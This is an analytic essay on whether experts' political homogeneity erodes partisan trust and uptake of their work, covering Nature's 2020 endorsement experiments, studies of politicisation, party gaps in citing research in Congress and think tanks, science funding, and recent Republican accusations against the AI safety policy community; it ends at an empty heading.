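The largest measured gap between Republican-led and Democratic-led states opened after vaccines arrived. By January 2023, Covid mortality was nearly 30% higher in the Republican-led states, which had lower vaccine uptake. The experts were right about the vaccines, but many Republicans did not follow their advice. Later revelations that claims about transmission had been overstated can't have started this reluctance, because polls showed Democrats were keener on the vaccine from the start of the rollout. Earlier conduct by health officials may have contributed, but so may conservative media, which Parmet accuses Macedo and Lee of ignoring.

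## Public trust: Nature's endorsement of Joe Biden and related experiments

In October 2020, four months after the open letter on the protests, the journal Nature endorsed Joe Biden for president and criticised Donald Trump's handling of the pandemic. In the summer of 2021, Zhang (*Political endorsement by Nature and trust in scientific expertise during COVID-19*, 2023) recruited 4,260 American adults online to test how the endorsement affected trust. Half, chosen at random, read a summary of the endorsement, with a screenshot and a link. The other half read about the new design of Nature's website and print edition. Both messages described Nature as one of the world's most prestigious journals.

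Zhang then compared 1,536 people who preferred Trump with 2,349 who preferred Biden. The table shows how much reading about the endorsement changed each group's trust, in standard deviations (a measure of how much the answers varied). The last column shows the gap in trust between the two groups among people who had not read about the endorsement.

| Statement | Change, Trump supporters | Change, Biden supporters | Gap without the endorsement |
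|---|---|---|---|
| Nature is informed | −0.85 | +0.11 | 0.39 |
| Nature is unbiased | −0.63 | +0.05 | 0.66 |
| US scientists are informed | −0.13 | +0.05 | 0.76 |
| US scientists are unbiased | −0.16 | +0.02 | 0.94 |

All the losses among Trump supporters are statistically significant, but only the first gain among Biden supporters is. The gap between the two groups in trust in Nature's knowledge grew to about three and a half times its original size, and the gap in views of its impartiality doubled. The gap over scientists in general grew by only about a fifth, so most of it predated the experiment.

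Participants could also request articles on how well vaccines worked against new variants of the virus, choosing among Nature, the Mayo Clinic and news websites. Among Trump supporters, 37% of those who weren't shown the endorsement asked for Nature's article, compared with about 23% of those who were. Clicking on a link takes little effort, but the Delta variant was spreading at the time, so people had a practical reason to want the information.

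Participants also read a statement, attributed to Nature, that 97% of climate scientists think humans are causing climate change. The endorsement, however, had no detectable effect on whether they believed it.

Trump supporters who had thought an endorsement very unlikely lost two to three times as much trust as those who were sure Nature had made one. Zhang takes this as a sign that people learned something about the journal rather than just reacting to a political message. If so, later endorsements may reduce trust less, because more readers will expect them.

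### Nature's defence and the attempts to check the result

Nature responded with an editorial when the study came out. It accepted that endorsing a candidate has drawbacks, but argued that silence does too and that Trump's record in office had made silence impossible. Zhang found little sign of an offsetting benefit. Reading the endorsement didn't change people's views of how well either candidate would handle Covid-19 or use scientific knowledge, and the data rule out all but small effects. However, he surveyed people months after the election, so he couldn't test whether the endorsement had influenced any votes. An editor might also think a journal has a duty to speak out even if it persuades nobody, which an experiment can't settle.

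In *Virtue Signaling by Scientific Journals Backfires, New Study Finds*, published in the magazine Reason, Bailey (2023) reports that the endorsement changed no minds but significantly undermined trust in science. That goes beyond the evidence. Zhang showed that reading about the endorsement can undermine trust, but he warns that the experiment doesn't show that the endorsement had this effect in the country at large. He didn't contact participants again, so nobody knows how long the effect lasted.

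*A Reproduction of "Political Endorsement by Nature and Trust in Scientific Expertise During COVID-19"* (Papadopoulos, Karatzas and Martin, 2024) reanalysed Zhang's data and confirmed the loss of trust in Nature. It found weaker evidence that Trump supporters lost trust in scientists generally. The reanalysis rules out calculation errors, but it used the same participants. A separate experiment, described in The Conversation by the researchers who ran it, used several journals' statements on the 2020 election. Trust in science fell slightly among people who learned about a statement, most of all among conservatives.

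### Losing trust on one's own side

Biden supporters didn't punish Nature for endorsing their candidate. But in other cases people do seem to dislike political conduct by institutions that share their politics. Clark, Isch and colleagues (2023), in *Politicization Undermines Trust in Institutions, Even Among the Ideologically Aligned Public*, report six studies with 5,925 American participants. (Cory Clark also led the survey of taboos among psychology professors.)

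In the first study, 621 people rated institutions' political makeup, their trustworthiness, and how much political values affected their work. The averages for four of the 40 institutions show the main result.

| | Political makeup (0 = nearly all liberal, 100 = nearly all conservative) | Influence of politics on the work (1–6) | Trustworthiness (1–6) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Librarians | 36 | 2.8 | 4.9 |
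| Journalists | 34 | 4.8 | 2.6 |
| Firefighters | 61 | 2.0 | 4.9 |
| Supreme Court | 65 | 5.0 | 2.9 |

People thought librarians and journalists were about equally liberal, yet they trusted librarians far more. Across all 40 institutions, trust had a correlation of −0.76 with the perceived influence of politics and close to zero with perceived political makeup. A later study of 30 academic disciplines gave similar results.

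Political makeup still matters, but liberals' greater trust in left-leaning professions and conservatives' lower trust in them roughly cancelled out in the average, because the sample had similar numbers of each. For 34 of the 40 institutions, people gave higher ratings when they thought the institution's members shared their politics, and this effect was about as large as the effect of perceived political influence. The ratings also can't show whether perceived political influence causes distrust or the reverse, since people who already distrust journalists may call their work political for that reason.

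Experiments deal with the second problem. Clark and colleagues invented a park rangers' association and told some participants that it had endorsed Biden or Trump in 2020. Either endorsement sharply reduced trust in the association and, to a lesser extent, in park rangers generally. Participants also voted on which of three organisations should receive a $100 donation. The table gives the share who chose the rangers.

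| | No endorsement | Endorsed Biden | Endorsed Trump |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden supporters | 64% | 52% | 13% |
| Trump supporters | 73% | 33% | 54% |

Endorsing the other side's candidate did the most damage, but even people who agreed with the endorsement were less generous. (The preprint also gives overall percentages, but these seem to be mislabelled, because they add up to 100 across the three versions of the story and not within each one.)

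In another experiment, participants read about a fictional society of economics professors that invited a former governor to speak and then discussed how Democratic or Republican values should shape its research. Trust in the society fell whichever party's values it discussed, and so did trust in economists generally. When the society instead discussed ways to keep politics out of research, trust was no higher than among participants who read nothing about politics.

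The results for park rangers and Nature may differ because rangers have no obvious reason to endorse anyone, whereas Nature was commenting on science and a pandemic, which Biden supporters may have seen as part of its job. An endorsement can reduce trust on both political sides or only one, but neither set of experiments found a gain large enough to make up for the loss.

### Composition without a political act

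To test whether political homogeneity itself reduces trust, researchers would have to tell people what share of a profession votes for each party, say nothing about its conduct, and compare their trust in the profession with that of people who heard a different figure or none. Such studies seem to be very rare.

Clark and colleagues came close, without intending to, to testing the effect of learning about a group's political makeup. In two of their experiments, participants read that a survey had found that over 82% of university professors were on the left, or that over 82% of police officers were on the right. Some also read that the organisation thought this imbalance helped its members pursue their shared values, and others that it was working to keep politics out of its work. These additions mostly didn't change participants' views of how political the organisation was. But the researchers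 couldn't measure the effect of the 82% figure itself, because every participant read it, including those in the control group.

Clark and colleagues suspect that people already had firm opinions about professors and police officers. Alternatively, people may have inferred from the figure alone that politics influenced the work. If so, composition alone would have much the same effect as politicisation. A group shown no figure would have helped to separate these explanations.

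Altenmüller, Wingen and Schulte (2024), in *Explaining Polarized Trust in Scientists*, asked 199 Americans to imagine scientists at a research institute that people often describe as either liberal or conservative. Conservatives trusted the liberal institute less than liberals did, and the pattern reversed for the conservative institute. The effect was very large. The study measured participants' politics and their trust in the scientists' honesty and good intentions on seven-point scales. For each step to the right in politics, the difference in trust between the two institutes shifted by 0.92 points in favor of the conservative one.

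But the description also said that many of the institute's research topics matched the core topics of the Democratic or Republican party. A reader could reasonably infer that politics was directing the research, so the experiment did not separate the effect of political composition from the effect of something close to politicisation.

Another of their experiments identified the scientists only by discipline. Participants imagined an institute of either sociologists, whom people generally see as liberal, or economists, whom they see as moderate. More conservative participants had less trust in the sociologists' integrity (a correlation of −0.20), but participants' politics were almost unrelated to their trust in the economists' integrity (−0.04). The difference between these correlations was barely significant, even on a lenient one-sided test, and there was no clear difference for trust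 in the scientists' expertise. Sociologists and economists also study different things, so their politics may not explain the difference in trust.

In an experiment that PsyPost describes, researchers attributed findings to a university with a liberal or a conservative reputation. Liberals found research from the conservative university less credible, but the university made no significant difference to conservatives, who doubted findings that contradicted their beliefs wherever they came from. This result is less favourable to the homogeneity claim, because critics of homogeneity worry mainly about losing conservatives' trust. In a large study, *Political ideology and trust in scientists in the USA*, Gligorić, van Kleef and Rutjens (2025) tested five ways of raising conservatives' trust in scientists, and none worked.

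A proper test of the effect of political composition on trust would need a large sample. Nature's endorsement lowered Trump supporters' trust in scientists' knowledge by 0.13 standard deviations. If the effect of composition were that small, the test would need about 930 conservatives in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

### Trust by party today

The latest polls show large gaps between the parties, though not always in the same direction. The rows below aren't directly comparable because the questions differ.

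| Share with at least moderate or fairly high trust | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Scientists, October 2025 | 90% | 65% |
| Higher education, June 2026 | 50% | 23% |
| Information from federal agencies, 2024 | 72% | 26% |
| Information from federal agencies, 2026 | 41% | 49% |

The figures for scientists come from Pew Research Center's *Americans’ confidence in scientists*, those for higher education from Gallup, and those for federal agencies from AP-NORC (2026). Even among Republicans, nearly two in three still have at least a fair amount of confidence in scientists. The public as a whole has about as much confidence in them as in the military, and much more than in business leaders and elected officials.

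Republican students are an exception to the pattern for universities. According to Semafor's *Republican students trust their colleges despite Trump scrutiny, poll finds* (2026), 62% of them say their college's leaders mostly act in students' best interests, compared with 55% of Democratic students. This may be partly because Republicans who distrust universities don't enrol, but it also suggests that attending a mostly liberal institution needn't make conservatives distrust the people who run it.

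### How much composition could explain

Changes in the political composition of expert communities can explain very little of the recent loss of trust, because trust fell too quickly. Republican confidence in scientists fell by 22 percentage points between April 2020 and December 2021 and has been fairly steady since, while Democrats' views have hardly changed. Most of today's 25-point gap between the parties therefore opened within 20 months. Republican confidence in higher education also fell, from 56% in 2015 to 20% in 2024, according to Gallup.

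A steady political imbalance among scientists could still contribute to a sudden loss of trust. People may have noticed it only when scientists became prominent in the pandemic, or they may have begun to mind it more as the parties grew more hostile to each other. In either case, the imbalance would have made Republicans more likely to distrust scientists, but it would not by itself explain why trust fell when it did.

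The makeup of the parties has also changed. Fifty years ago, Republicans trusted scientists more than Democrats did. Schulman, Druckman and colleagues (2026), in *Continuity and Change in Trust in Scientists in the United States*, found that the kinds of people who trust scientists less, such as the religious and those without degrees, have stayed much the same but have moved between the parties. This movement can create a gap in trust between the parties even if nobody changes their mind about science.

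Education alone probably can't account for the whole gap. Suppose 90% of graduates and 75% of other people trust scientists, whatever their party. If half of one party's members are graduates and 30% of the other's are, trust will be 82.5% in the first and 79.5% in the second, a gap of three points. Even if every graduate joined one party and everyone else joined the other, the gap would be 15 points. Religion and other differences would add to this, but people change parties gradually, so sorting is also a poor explanation for a sharp drop in 2020 and 2021.

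Political leaders can change trust much faster. Democrats' trust in information from federal agencies was 46 points higher than Republicans' in 2024, under Biden, but 8 points lower in 2026, under Trump. The Trump administration cut the federal workforce in this period, but the remaining staff's politics can't have changed nearly that much. *Partisan Trust in the Federal Reserve* (Binder, Couture and Smit, 2024) found that trust in America's central bank is also highest in the president's party. *Dynamic Landscape of Institutional Trust*, a panel study of 26,423 Americans, links changes in trust in the presidency after the 2020 election to later changes in trust in scientists.

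Yet Trump's return to office didn't restore Republicans' confidence in scientists, which was about the same in October 2025 as a year earlier. People may see federal agencies as belonging to whoever is president, but see scientists as a group with its own politics. The lack of change is some evidence that scientists' political reputation has a lasting effect on confidence in them, and their actual politics presumably help create that reputation.

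Differences between fields also fit this explanation. In a 2021 survey reported in UnHerd, 81% of Democratic voters but only 34% of Republican voters trusted professors of social science and humanities, a gap of 47 points. For science, mathematics and engineering, the gap was 22. If professors' politics accounted for all of the 25-point difference between these gaps, they would explain at least about half of the 47-point gap. But social science and the humanities also cover more subjects on which the parties disagree, so the true share could be much smaller. Professors' politics may therefore explain a fair part of why Republicans trust some fields less than others, but they explain little of the timing of the fall in Republicans' trust.

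### The demand that Harvard audit its viewpoints

Americans who lack confidence in higher education most often say that colleges push political agendas, cost too much and prepare students poorly for work, according to Higher Ed Dive. In April 2025 the Trump administration acted on the first complaint by making Harvard's federal funding conditional on hiring an outside auditor to examine the viewpoint diversity of its students, faculty, staff and leadership. Each department had to have diverse viewpoints, and Harvard would have to recruit a "critical mass" of new faculty for any that didn't.

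The best argument for the demand is that taxpayers of both parties pay for university research, and that departments which choose their own new members are unlikely to correct an imbalance on their own. The government also said Harvard had failed to protect Jewish students from harassment. Harvard's president, Alan Garber, replied that no government should dictate what a private university teaches or whom it hires. An official who can demand more conservatives can also decide which opinions count as conservative, and a later administration could use the same power for the opposite purpose.

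The demand was also hard to carry out consistently. It required Harvard to abolish ideological tests in hiring, but the university could hardly recruit people for their viewpoints without asking about them. An auditor would have faced all the problems of measuring political views by registration, donations or surveys, and would have had to decide what viewpoint diversity means in a chemistry department. If people distrust institutions whose work seems political, hiring professors for their opinions because a president ordered it could easily deepen that distrust.

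Harvard refused, and the government froze about $2.2 billion in grants. The university sued, and in September 2025 a federal judge ruled that the cuts were unlawful retaliation for protected speech and that the government had skipped the procedures that civil rights law requires. The judge didn't decide whether Harvard has too little viewpoint diversity. The administration appealed.

In Gallup's June 2026 poll, Republican confidence in higher education was 23%, barely above its 2024 level. Democrats' confidence had fallen 11 points in a year, to the lowest Gallup has recorded for them. The poll doesn't show whether they were reacting to the government's campaign, the universities' response or something else, such as the cost of a degree. But professors were still mostly Democrats, so sharing a party with them didn't stop Democrats from losing trust in universities.

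## Congress and think tanks: which research each party uses

A lawmaker can distrust scientists and still use their findings, so surveys of trust don't measure which research reaches policy. To study this, *Partisan disparities in the use of science in policy* (Furnas, LaPira and Wang, 2025) links Overton, a database of policy documents and their references, to Dimensions, which covers about 122 million academic publications. The researchers took 49,345 reports and hearing records from congressional committees and 191,118 documents from 121 American think tanks with a clear ideological leaning, and matched about 424,000 references in them to scientific papers. They classified each committee as Democratic or Republican by the party that controlled it.

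### How often each side cites research

The researchers estimate that the share of policy documents citing at least one scientific paper rose from less than 20% in 1995 to more than 35% in 2020. But documents from Democratic committees were nearly 1.8 times as likely to cite research as those from Republican committees, and documents from left-leaning think tanks were more than five times as likely to do so as those from right-leaning ones.

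A 2024 draft by Furnas and colleagues labels these as odds ratios in its figures, so the differences in citation rates are smaller than they sound. The odds of an event are the chance that it happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If 10% of Republican committees' documents cited research, an odds ratio of 1.8 would put the Democratic figure at about 17%. If 20% of right-leaning think tanks' documents did, an odds ratio of five would put the left-leaning figure at about 56%, a little under three times the share.

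When control of a committee passed from Republicans to Democrats, the committee produced an average of 196 more citations in the next two-year Congress. The researchers found no similar rise in the Congresses before a switch, so which committees each party controlled doesn't fully explain the gap. Democratic committees cited more research in 20 of 23 scientific fields, and left-leaning think tanks did so in all 23.

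Much of the committee material is hearing transcripts and witnesses' written statements, so the count depends partly on who testifies. A professor whose statement has fifty references adds fifty citations even if no member of Congress reads them. The minority party invites some of the witnesses, but those witnesses' references count towards the party in control, which probably makes the two parties look more alike than they are.

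The two sides differ less in how prominent their cited research is, and both draw heavily on papers that scientists often cite. Among papers that only Democratic committees cited, 48% were in the top 5% for scientific citations in their field and year, compared with 44% of those that only Republican committees cited. For think tanks, the figures were 44% on the left and 38% on the right.

### Different papers on the same subject

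Some difference in the papers each side cites would occur even if politics played no part. A paper with only one policy citation can't have one from each side. If Democrats make a share q of all citations and politics is irrelevant, the chance that a paper with k citations has at least one from each party is

1 − q^k − (1 − q)^k

With q at 70%, the chance is 42% for a paper with two citations and 83% for one with five. Furnas and his co-authors estimated the overlap expected by chance in a similar way, shuffling the party labels while keeping the number of citations for each paper and each party the same. The last row of the table comes from their follow-up study, *Bipartisan-cited science is rare, unevenly distributed, and disproportionately influential* (Furnas and Wang, 2026).

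| Share of papers that both sides cite | Observed | Expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Congress, papers with at least two citations | 31.1% | 58.7% |
| Think tanks, papers with at least two citations | 20.5% | 50.6% |
| Congress and think tanks together | 6.7% | 14.1% |

The 6.7% comes from about 424,000 citations to 191,244 papers. It is far below the other observed figures, so it seems to include papers cited only once, although the study's methods section mentions a minimum of two citations. The comparison with chance is more informative than the level of overlap. In each row, the overlap is roughly half of what chance would produce. Habit may explain part of that shortfall, since a think tank that cites the same papers in every report reduces the overlap, whatever its reasons for choosing them.

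In Congress, the overlap between the papers each party cited reached the expected level only among papers with at least 14 citations. This is a modest result, because with that many citations, chance alone would give nearly every paper at least one from each party, and a split of 13 to 1 would count as shared.

The parties' agendas explain some of the difference. Under Democrats, the House Energy and Commerce Committee cited more research on abortion, drunk driving and gun violence, while under Republicans it cited more on health insurance costs, opioids and air pollution. To allow for this, Furnas and colleagues paired documents with nearly identical titles. The overlap in citations was still about as far below chance, and the research cited was more alike in documents from the same side than in documents from opposite sides.

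In one pair of documents on the minimum wage, the left-leaning Urban Institute cited several papers on how a minimum wage affects the distribution of income, while the right-leaning Employment Policies Institute cited almost only papers on jobs and labour supply. Only one of the 62 papers cited appeared in both documents. Both sets of papers are relevant, so someone who read only one document would miss one side of the trade-off.

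### The papers that both sides cite

Papers used by both parties are concentrated in research on markets, taxation, health care costs and drug prices, and are scarce in research on environmental governance, social inequality, race and gender. Overlap is relatively high in economics, but it is still about half of what chance would produce, compared with 20 to 25% in computer science and the humanities.

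Furnas and Wang found that scientists cite the shared papers about 63 times as often as the average paper in the same field, compared with about 35 times for papers that only one side cites. Shared papers also get more media attention, are older when policymakers cite them and are less likely to be preprints, which have not yet passed peer review. These differences remained when the researchers compared papers on nearly the same topic.

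Famous papers get more citations of every kind, and by the formula above, a paper with more policy citations is more likely to have one from each side. Matching papers by topic doesn't remove this advantage. Citations from both parties therefore aren't enough to show that strong evidence persuades both. A shared citation needn't mean agreement either. In Kellogg Insight's *Divided in Politics, United in Science?* (2026), Furnas says that one side may sometimes cite a paper favourably and the other unfavourably.

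Think tank documents that cited papers used by both sides received 37% more citations from other policy documents than those citing only papers used by one side, after adjusting for the think tank, year, topic and other factors. The difference was 65% for right-leaning think tanks and 26% for left-leaning ones. Citing research that the other side also uses may make a report more credible, or better analysts may both choose such research and write better reports.

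### Where Congress gets its research

Lawmakers often get research second-hand. *The Production of Policy Knowledge in the United States* (Kim, Furnas and Wang, preprint, August 2026) examined about two million documents from more than 200 think tanks and 100 government organisations. When government bodies cited a policy document that drew on scientific papers, that document most often came from a think tank. House committees were more likely to cite left-leaning think tanks when Democrats held the majority and right-leaning ones when Republicans did.

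Think tanks also mostly cite their own side. Left-leaning ones cite each other about ten times as often as they cite right-leaning ones, while right-leaning ones cite each other a little more than twice as often as they cite left-leaning ones. Some of this asymmetry arises because the sample has 72 left-leaning think tanks and 49 right-leaning ones. If each were equally likely to be cited, both sides would cite left-leaning think tanks about 1.5 times as often as right-leaning ones. Compared with that baseline, left-leaning think tanks favour their own side by a factor of about seven and right-leaning ones by a factor of about three. Left-leaning think tanks have become more insular over two decades, while right-leaning ones show no clear trend.

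Think tanks cite their own side less when both the citing and the cited document draw on research, and less still when that research is highly cited. They mostly cite organisations without a clear ideology instead, such as RAND and the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER), and don't cite their opponents much more. Kim and colleagues can't say whether science reduces partisanship or whether less partisan subjects attract more science.

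The reliance on such organisations is some evidence against the claim that Republicans ignore a field because its members lean one way. Right-leaning think tanks cite the NBER even though it publishes the work of academic economists, who lean Democratic. Kim and colleagues classified organisations by their positions on bills, their membership of a conservative network and the wording of their mission statements, so a "non-ideological" organisation could employ mostly Democrats. Conservative readers may care more about an organisation's reputation and conduct than about how its employees vote, although they may also pick out the papers that suit them.

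### Why Republicans might cite less research

Republicans may cite less research than Democrats because most of the people who produce it are Democrats, as critics of homogeneity can argue, or because Republicans are less interested in research of any kind. They cite less in almost every field, including fields with little political content, which is consistent with the second explanation. Furnas and colleagues surveyed about 3,500 congressional staff, officials, lobbyists and other political professionals. Among Democrats, 96% at least partially trusted scientists to produce unbiased and accurate knowledge, compared with 64% of Republicans. Scientists had the complete trust of 44% of Democrats and 10% of Republicans.

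In Boston University's *Policymakers Are Entitled to Their Own Opinions* (2024), the public health researcher Matthew Motta argues that Republican politicians gain votes by not deferring to scientists, because many Republican voters resent scientists. This is plausible, but homogeneity could still be a cause, since voters may resent scientists partly for the scientists' politics. The switches in committee control don't rule it out either, because a new majority may be reacting to political leanings that experts already had.

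In a preliminary analysis of hearing witnesses, Furnas and colleagues found no sign that Republicans relied more on people from outside universities and research organisations, as they might if they got their evidence elsewhere, for example from industry.

Differences in topic can't explain the whole gap, because Democrats cited more research even in documents about similar issues. But two documents with the same title may address different questions, as the minimum wage example shows, so topic choice could explain more of the gap than the matched comparison suggests.

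Politicians may also cite papers for show, to support a position they already hold. Furnas and colleagues tested a related idea, that Republicans use hearings more for partisan messages and less for gathering information. The citation gap between the parties was about the same on highly politicised issues as on others, which counts against this explanation. But the test doesn't show whether citations changed anyone's mind. If both parties cite research mostly for show, the party that cites more of it may not be more influenced by it.

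People who cite for show need papers that support them, and Democrats may have more to choose from. Suppose a field has 100 papers that help the Democratic case on some issue and 40 that help the Republican case. If each party cites a tenth of the papers useful to it, Democrats will cite ten and Republicans four, although both are equally keen on research and neither cares who wrote it. In general,

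citations = (useful papers available) × (share of them that the party uses)

and a count of citations can't separate the two factors.

Homogeneity could cause this shortage of useful papers. Furnas and colleagues raise the possibility that scientists, who are mostly Democrats, study issues that matter more to Democratic policymakers. If so, the remedy would be to study neglected questions, and making the field look less partisan would achieve little. But the shortage may also arise because the evidence on an issue favours one side, in which case a politically balanced field would produce much the same papers.

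### Funding is a different kind of support

*Partisan disparities in the funding of science in the United States* (Furnas, Fishman and colleagues, 2025) tracks 171 federal budget accounts for science and research from 1980 to 2020. Allowing for the size of the whole budget, the average account received about $150 million more a year when Republicans controlled the House and about $100 million more under a Republican president. Control of the Senate made no clear difference. This is some evidence against the explanation that Republicans cite less research because they value science less in general, since they would then probably also spend less on it.

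Outside defence, the National Institutes of Health received significantly more funding under Republican Houses and under Republican presidents, while Department of Energy science accounts tended to receive less under Republican Houses.

The evidence isn't strong enough to show that Republican control causes higher science spending. When the analysis controlled more fully for the economy and other factors, the estimates stayed similar in size but were no longer statistically significant. The House changed hands only four times in the period, so anything else that differed between the stretches of Republican and Democratic control could produce the result. The researchers suggest that Democrats had more competing priorities, such as health care and education, and that Republicans may like science spending because much of it goes to private companies.

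Still, the data don't support the idea that Republicans underfunded science in those decades. The share of federal grants going to each research field also didn't change noticeably with control of Congress, as it might have if Republicans had cut funding for the most left-leaning fields. Prominent House Republicans did try three times between 2009 and 2012 to cut or abolish the National Science Foundation's funding for political science. But agencies and peer reviewers choose most individual grants, so the stable shares may reflect their choices more than what Republicans wanted.

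The pattern has partly held during the second Trump administration. In the Atlantic article *The Republicans Made Peace With Science* (2026), Furnas and Wang report that the administration sought to cut the National Science Foundation by 57% and NASA by 24%, but Congress, with Republicans in control of both chambers, cut them by 3.4% and 1.6%. In a Pew Research Center survey, supporters of both parties broadly agreed that the United States should be a world leader in science. Citations measure only the use of research in policy arguments, so a party that seldom cites research can still fund it and want the country to excel at it.

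### A comparison that could separate the explanations

Comparing fields with different political balances would help to show whether homogeneity reduces uptake. For each field, a researcher could estimate

citation gap = a + b × (Democratic share of the field) + c × (slant of its findings) + d × (its topics) + error

where the citation gap is how much more often Democrats cite the field than Republicans do. The constant a would capture Republicans' lower general demand for research, and c and d would capture the supply of useful findings and the choice of topics. If Republicans avoid fields because of their members' politics, b should be positive even after those adjustments.

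Some of the data already exist. Furnas and colleagues estimated the citation gap for each field, and voter registration counts show the political balance of many fields. The researcher would also need to account for how often policymakers cite each field. *Science cited in policy documents* (2024), another study based on Overton, found that about 3.9% of scientific publications are cited in policy documents, and that these publications are spread unevenly across fields.

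No one appears to have published such a comparison. Furnas and colleagues leave the question of how scientists' politics affect the use of their work to future research.

The overlap figures are weak and mixed evidence for the homogeneity claim. Economics is less one-sided than the humanities and has more shared papers relative to chance, as the claim would predict. But computer science has as low an overlap relative to chance as the humanities, even though its politics are presumably closer to those of engineering, the least Democratic field in the count of state flagships. Overlap is also the wrong measure for testing the claim, because it can be low when both parties cite a field heavily but choose different papers.

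A comparison of whole fields would have little statistical power. With 22 fields, the correlation between political balance and the citation gap would have to be about 0.57 for an 80% chance of detecting it. The most one-sided fields also tend to study the subjects on which the parties disagree most, so the result would depend heavily on the adjustments for topic and slant.

A better test would compare papers on the same question. For example, economists and sociologists both study the minimum wage, so a researcher could check whether Republicans cite the economists more when both reach the same conclusion. An even cleaner test would be an experiment that asks congressional staff whether they would use a study in a memo, and varies only what they are told about the political makeup of the study's field.

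## AI safety policy: whether a partisan reputation costs trust and influence

Nobody appears to have run that experiment on congressional staff. But since October 2025, Trump administration officials have told lawmakers and the public that the AI safety policy community, which works to reduce severe risks from advanced AI, belongs to the left. This is similar to the experiment, except that it has no control group. If a partisan reputation reduces experts' influence, Republicans should have become less willing to adopt the rules this community wants.

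No survey seems to cover the community itself, but two from 2024 cover groups that overlap with it. *Key takeaways from our alignment research survey* (Berg, Rosenblatt and Pop, 2024) covers about 125 technical researchers who try to make AI systems do what people intend. About 55% called themselves progressive and only four people chose conservative. Nearly all had answered an appeal on one website. The other survey covered effective altruism, a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to try to work out how to do the most good. Many people in AI safety come from that movement. *How 'Effective Altruism' went from fringe philosophy to Trump's AI villain* (Forlini, 2026) reports that 70% of the survey's respondents leaned left and fewer than 5% leaned right. Neither survey reports separately on people who work on policy, and both took place before the attacks, so they can't show whether anyone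 has changed sides since.

### The accusations and the replies

David Sacks, the White House's AI adviser, made the best-known accusation on 14 October 2025. Jack Clark, a co-founder of the AI company Anthropic, had published an essay saying that people grow powerful AI systems without fully understanding them. Sacks replied on X that Anthropic was "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering" (Pietsch, 2025, *Anthropic Is Running a Strategy Based on Fear-Mongering*). Regulatory capture means bending regulation to suit one's own business. Sacks also held Anthropic "principally responsible" for a rush of state AI rules that he thought were hurting start-ups.

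The same week, Sriram Krishnan, another White House adviser, said that effective altruists and the AI safety lobby had traditionally sided with the left and were angry about losing influence. *Reid Hoffman rallies behind Anthropic in clash with Trump administration* (Nolan, 2025) reports that he accused safety groups of using their sway in California to "sneak in" AI laws for the whole country. Critics also complained that Anthropic had hired former Biden administration officials.

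Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, responded by publicly agreeing with Vice President JD Vance that AI policy should encourage helpful uses, such as medicine, and limit harmful ones. But Amodei had earlier likened Trump to a "feudal warlord", and Sacks said the company had chosen to present itself as the administration's enemy. The investor Reid Hoffman, a well-known opponent of Trump whose firm has a stake in Anthropic, called the company "one of the good guys". This probably did little to persuade Republicans, and Sacks immediately attacked Hoffman for funding campaigns against the president.

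In November Sacks claimed that a "Doomer Industrial Complex" had spent $1 billion to turn Americans against AI. He relied on Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a writer on technology culture who has mapped hundreds of organisations concerned with extinction risk from AI. She traces much of their money to a few donors, above all the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz. His foundation, Open Philanthropy, told Roytburg (2025, *You don't hate AI because of genuine dislike*) that it supports nonpartisan work and that leaders across the political spectrum share its concern about the risks. Matthew Adelstein, a student who writes about effective altruism, added that rich people's concern about a risk is no argument against it.

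In March 2026, The Dossier, a partisan newsletter, attacked Humans First, a group that campaigned for AI regulation with supporters from both parties. The newsletter called the group a front through which effective altruists used conservative voices to promote a progressive plan for censorship, and Sacks repeated the accusation. A conservative member objected that this misrepresented the campaign. A month later, Humans First appointed Amy Kremer, a longtime Republican activist, as its chair. It announced that it would work only with conservatives and that its progressive staff would leave to form their own organisation. Kremer said she was fighting the same technology billionaires who had banned Trump from their platforms.

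By September 2026 the attacks came from several parts of the government. The Department of War posted "Americanism, not effective altruism", and Emil Michael, one of its under secretaries, called the movement's ideology dangerous.

### Composition, conduct, funding and motive

These accusations concern different things, and only some of them are about political homogeneity.

| Accusation | What it concerns | Evidence that would support it |
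|---|---|---|
| Anthropic spreads fear to win favourable rules | Commercial motive | Lobbying for rules that cost its rivals more than they cost Anthropic |
| AI safety groups are allies of the left | Composition and conduct | Members' politics, and a record of helping one party |
| Anthropic hires former Biden officials | Composition | A comparison with the policy staff of other AI companies |
| Donors have manufactured public fear | Funding | Signs that the messages they paid for changed opinion |
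| Humans First is a front | Funding and honesty | Hidden payments, or instructions from donors |

The charge that Anthropic backs regulation for commercial gain fits the record poorly. Anthropic was the only major AI company to support California's SB 53, which requires more openness from leading AI developers, including Anthropic. Rules that bind only the largest developers would be a poor way to hurt start-ups, though a big company can still absorb the cost of paperwork more easily than its nearest rival. A technology trade group counted 1,134 state AI bills in 2025, and one company is unlikely to have been behind most of them.

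Albergotti (2025), in *White House feud with Anthropic reveals broader AI safety concerns*, thinks Clark and Amodei mean what they say. The AI safety commentator Liron Shapira agrees that Anthropic's employees are sincere, but calls the company hypocritical because it builds the technology anyway. *The AI Preference Cascade Reaches Farther*, a post on the blog thezvi, argues that companies using fear as marketing wouldn't discourage their staff from talking about extinction. That is reasonable, but such a company might do so because it wants its executives to control the message.

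Weiss-Blatt is right that the field depends on few donors, and a shared funder can produce blind spots whichever party its grantees support. Sacks's further claim, that the money bought public opinion, is much weaker. Some of the $1 billion was for studying the risks, not for publicity. As evidence, he cited a poll in which 83% of Chinese respondents but only 39% of Americans thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in too many ways for that gap to show the effect of donations. In *Governing Artificial Intelligence*, a survey of seven countries, Lundgren and Tallberg (2026) found that Chinese respondents were also among the most supportive of regulation. So people can favor both AI and its regulation without being influenced by American donors.

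The Dossier's best evidence against Humans First is that the people who incorporated the group worked at the Center for AI Safety, which had received more than $12 million from Moskovitz's foundation (now called Coefficient Giving). This shows a connection, but not that the donors wrote the group's message. The newsletter also treats any response from the group as evidence of guilt. It called the group's work with both parties a disguise, and when the group chose a conservative chair, the newsletter called her "window dressing".

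The complaint about former Biden officials is probably accurate, though partisanship need not explain the hiring. After four years of a Democratic administration, most people with recent experience of federal AI policy had worked for Democrats, so any company that wanted such experience would have hired some of them. A Republican official could still reasonably wonder whose side these hires were on.

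### Opinion on AI rules by party

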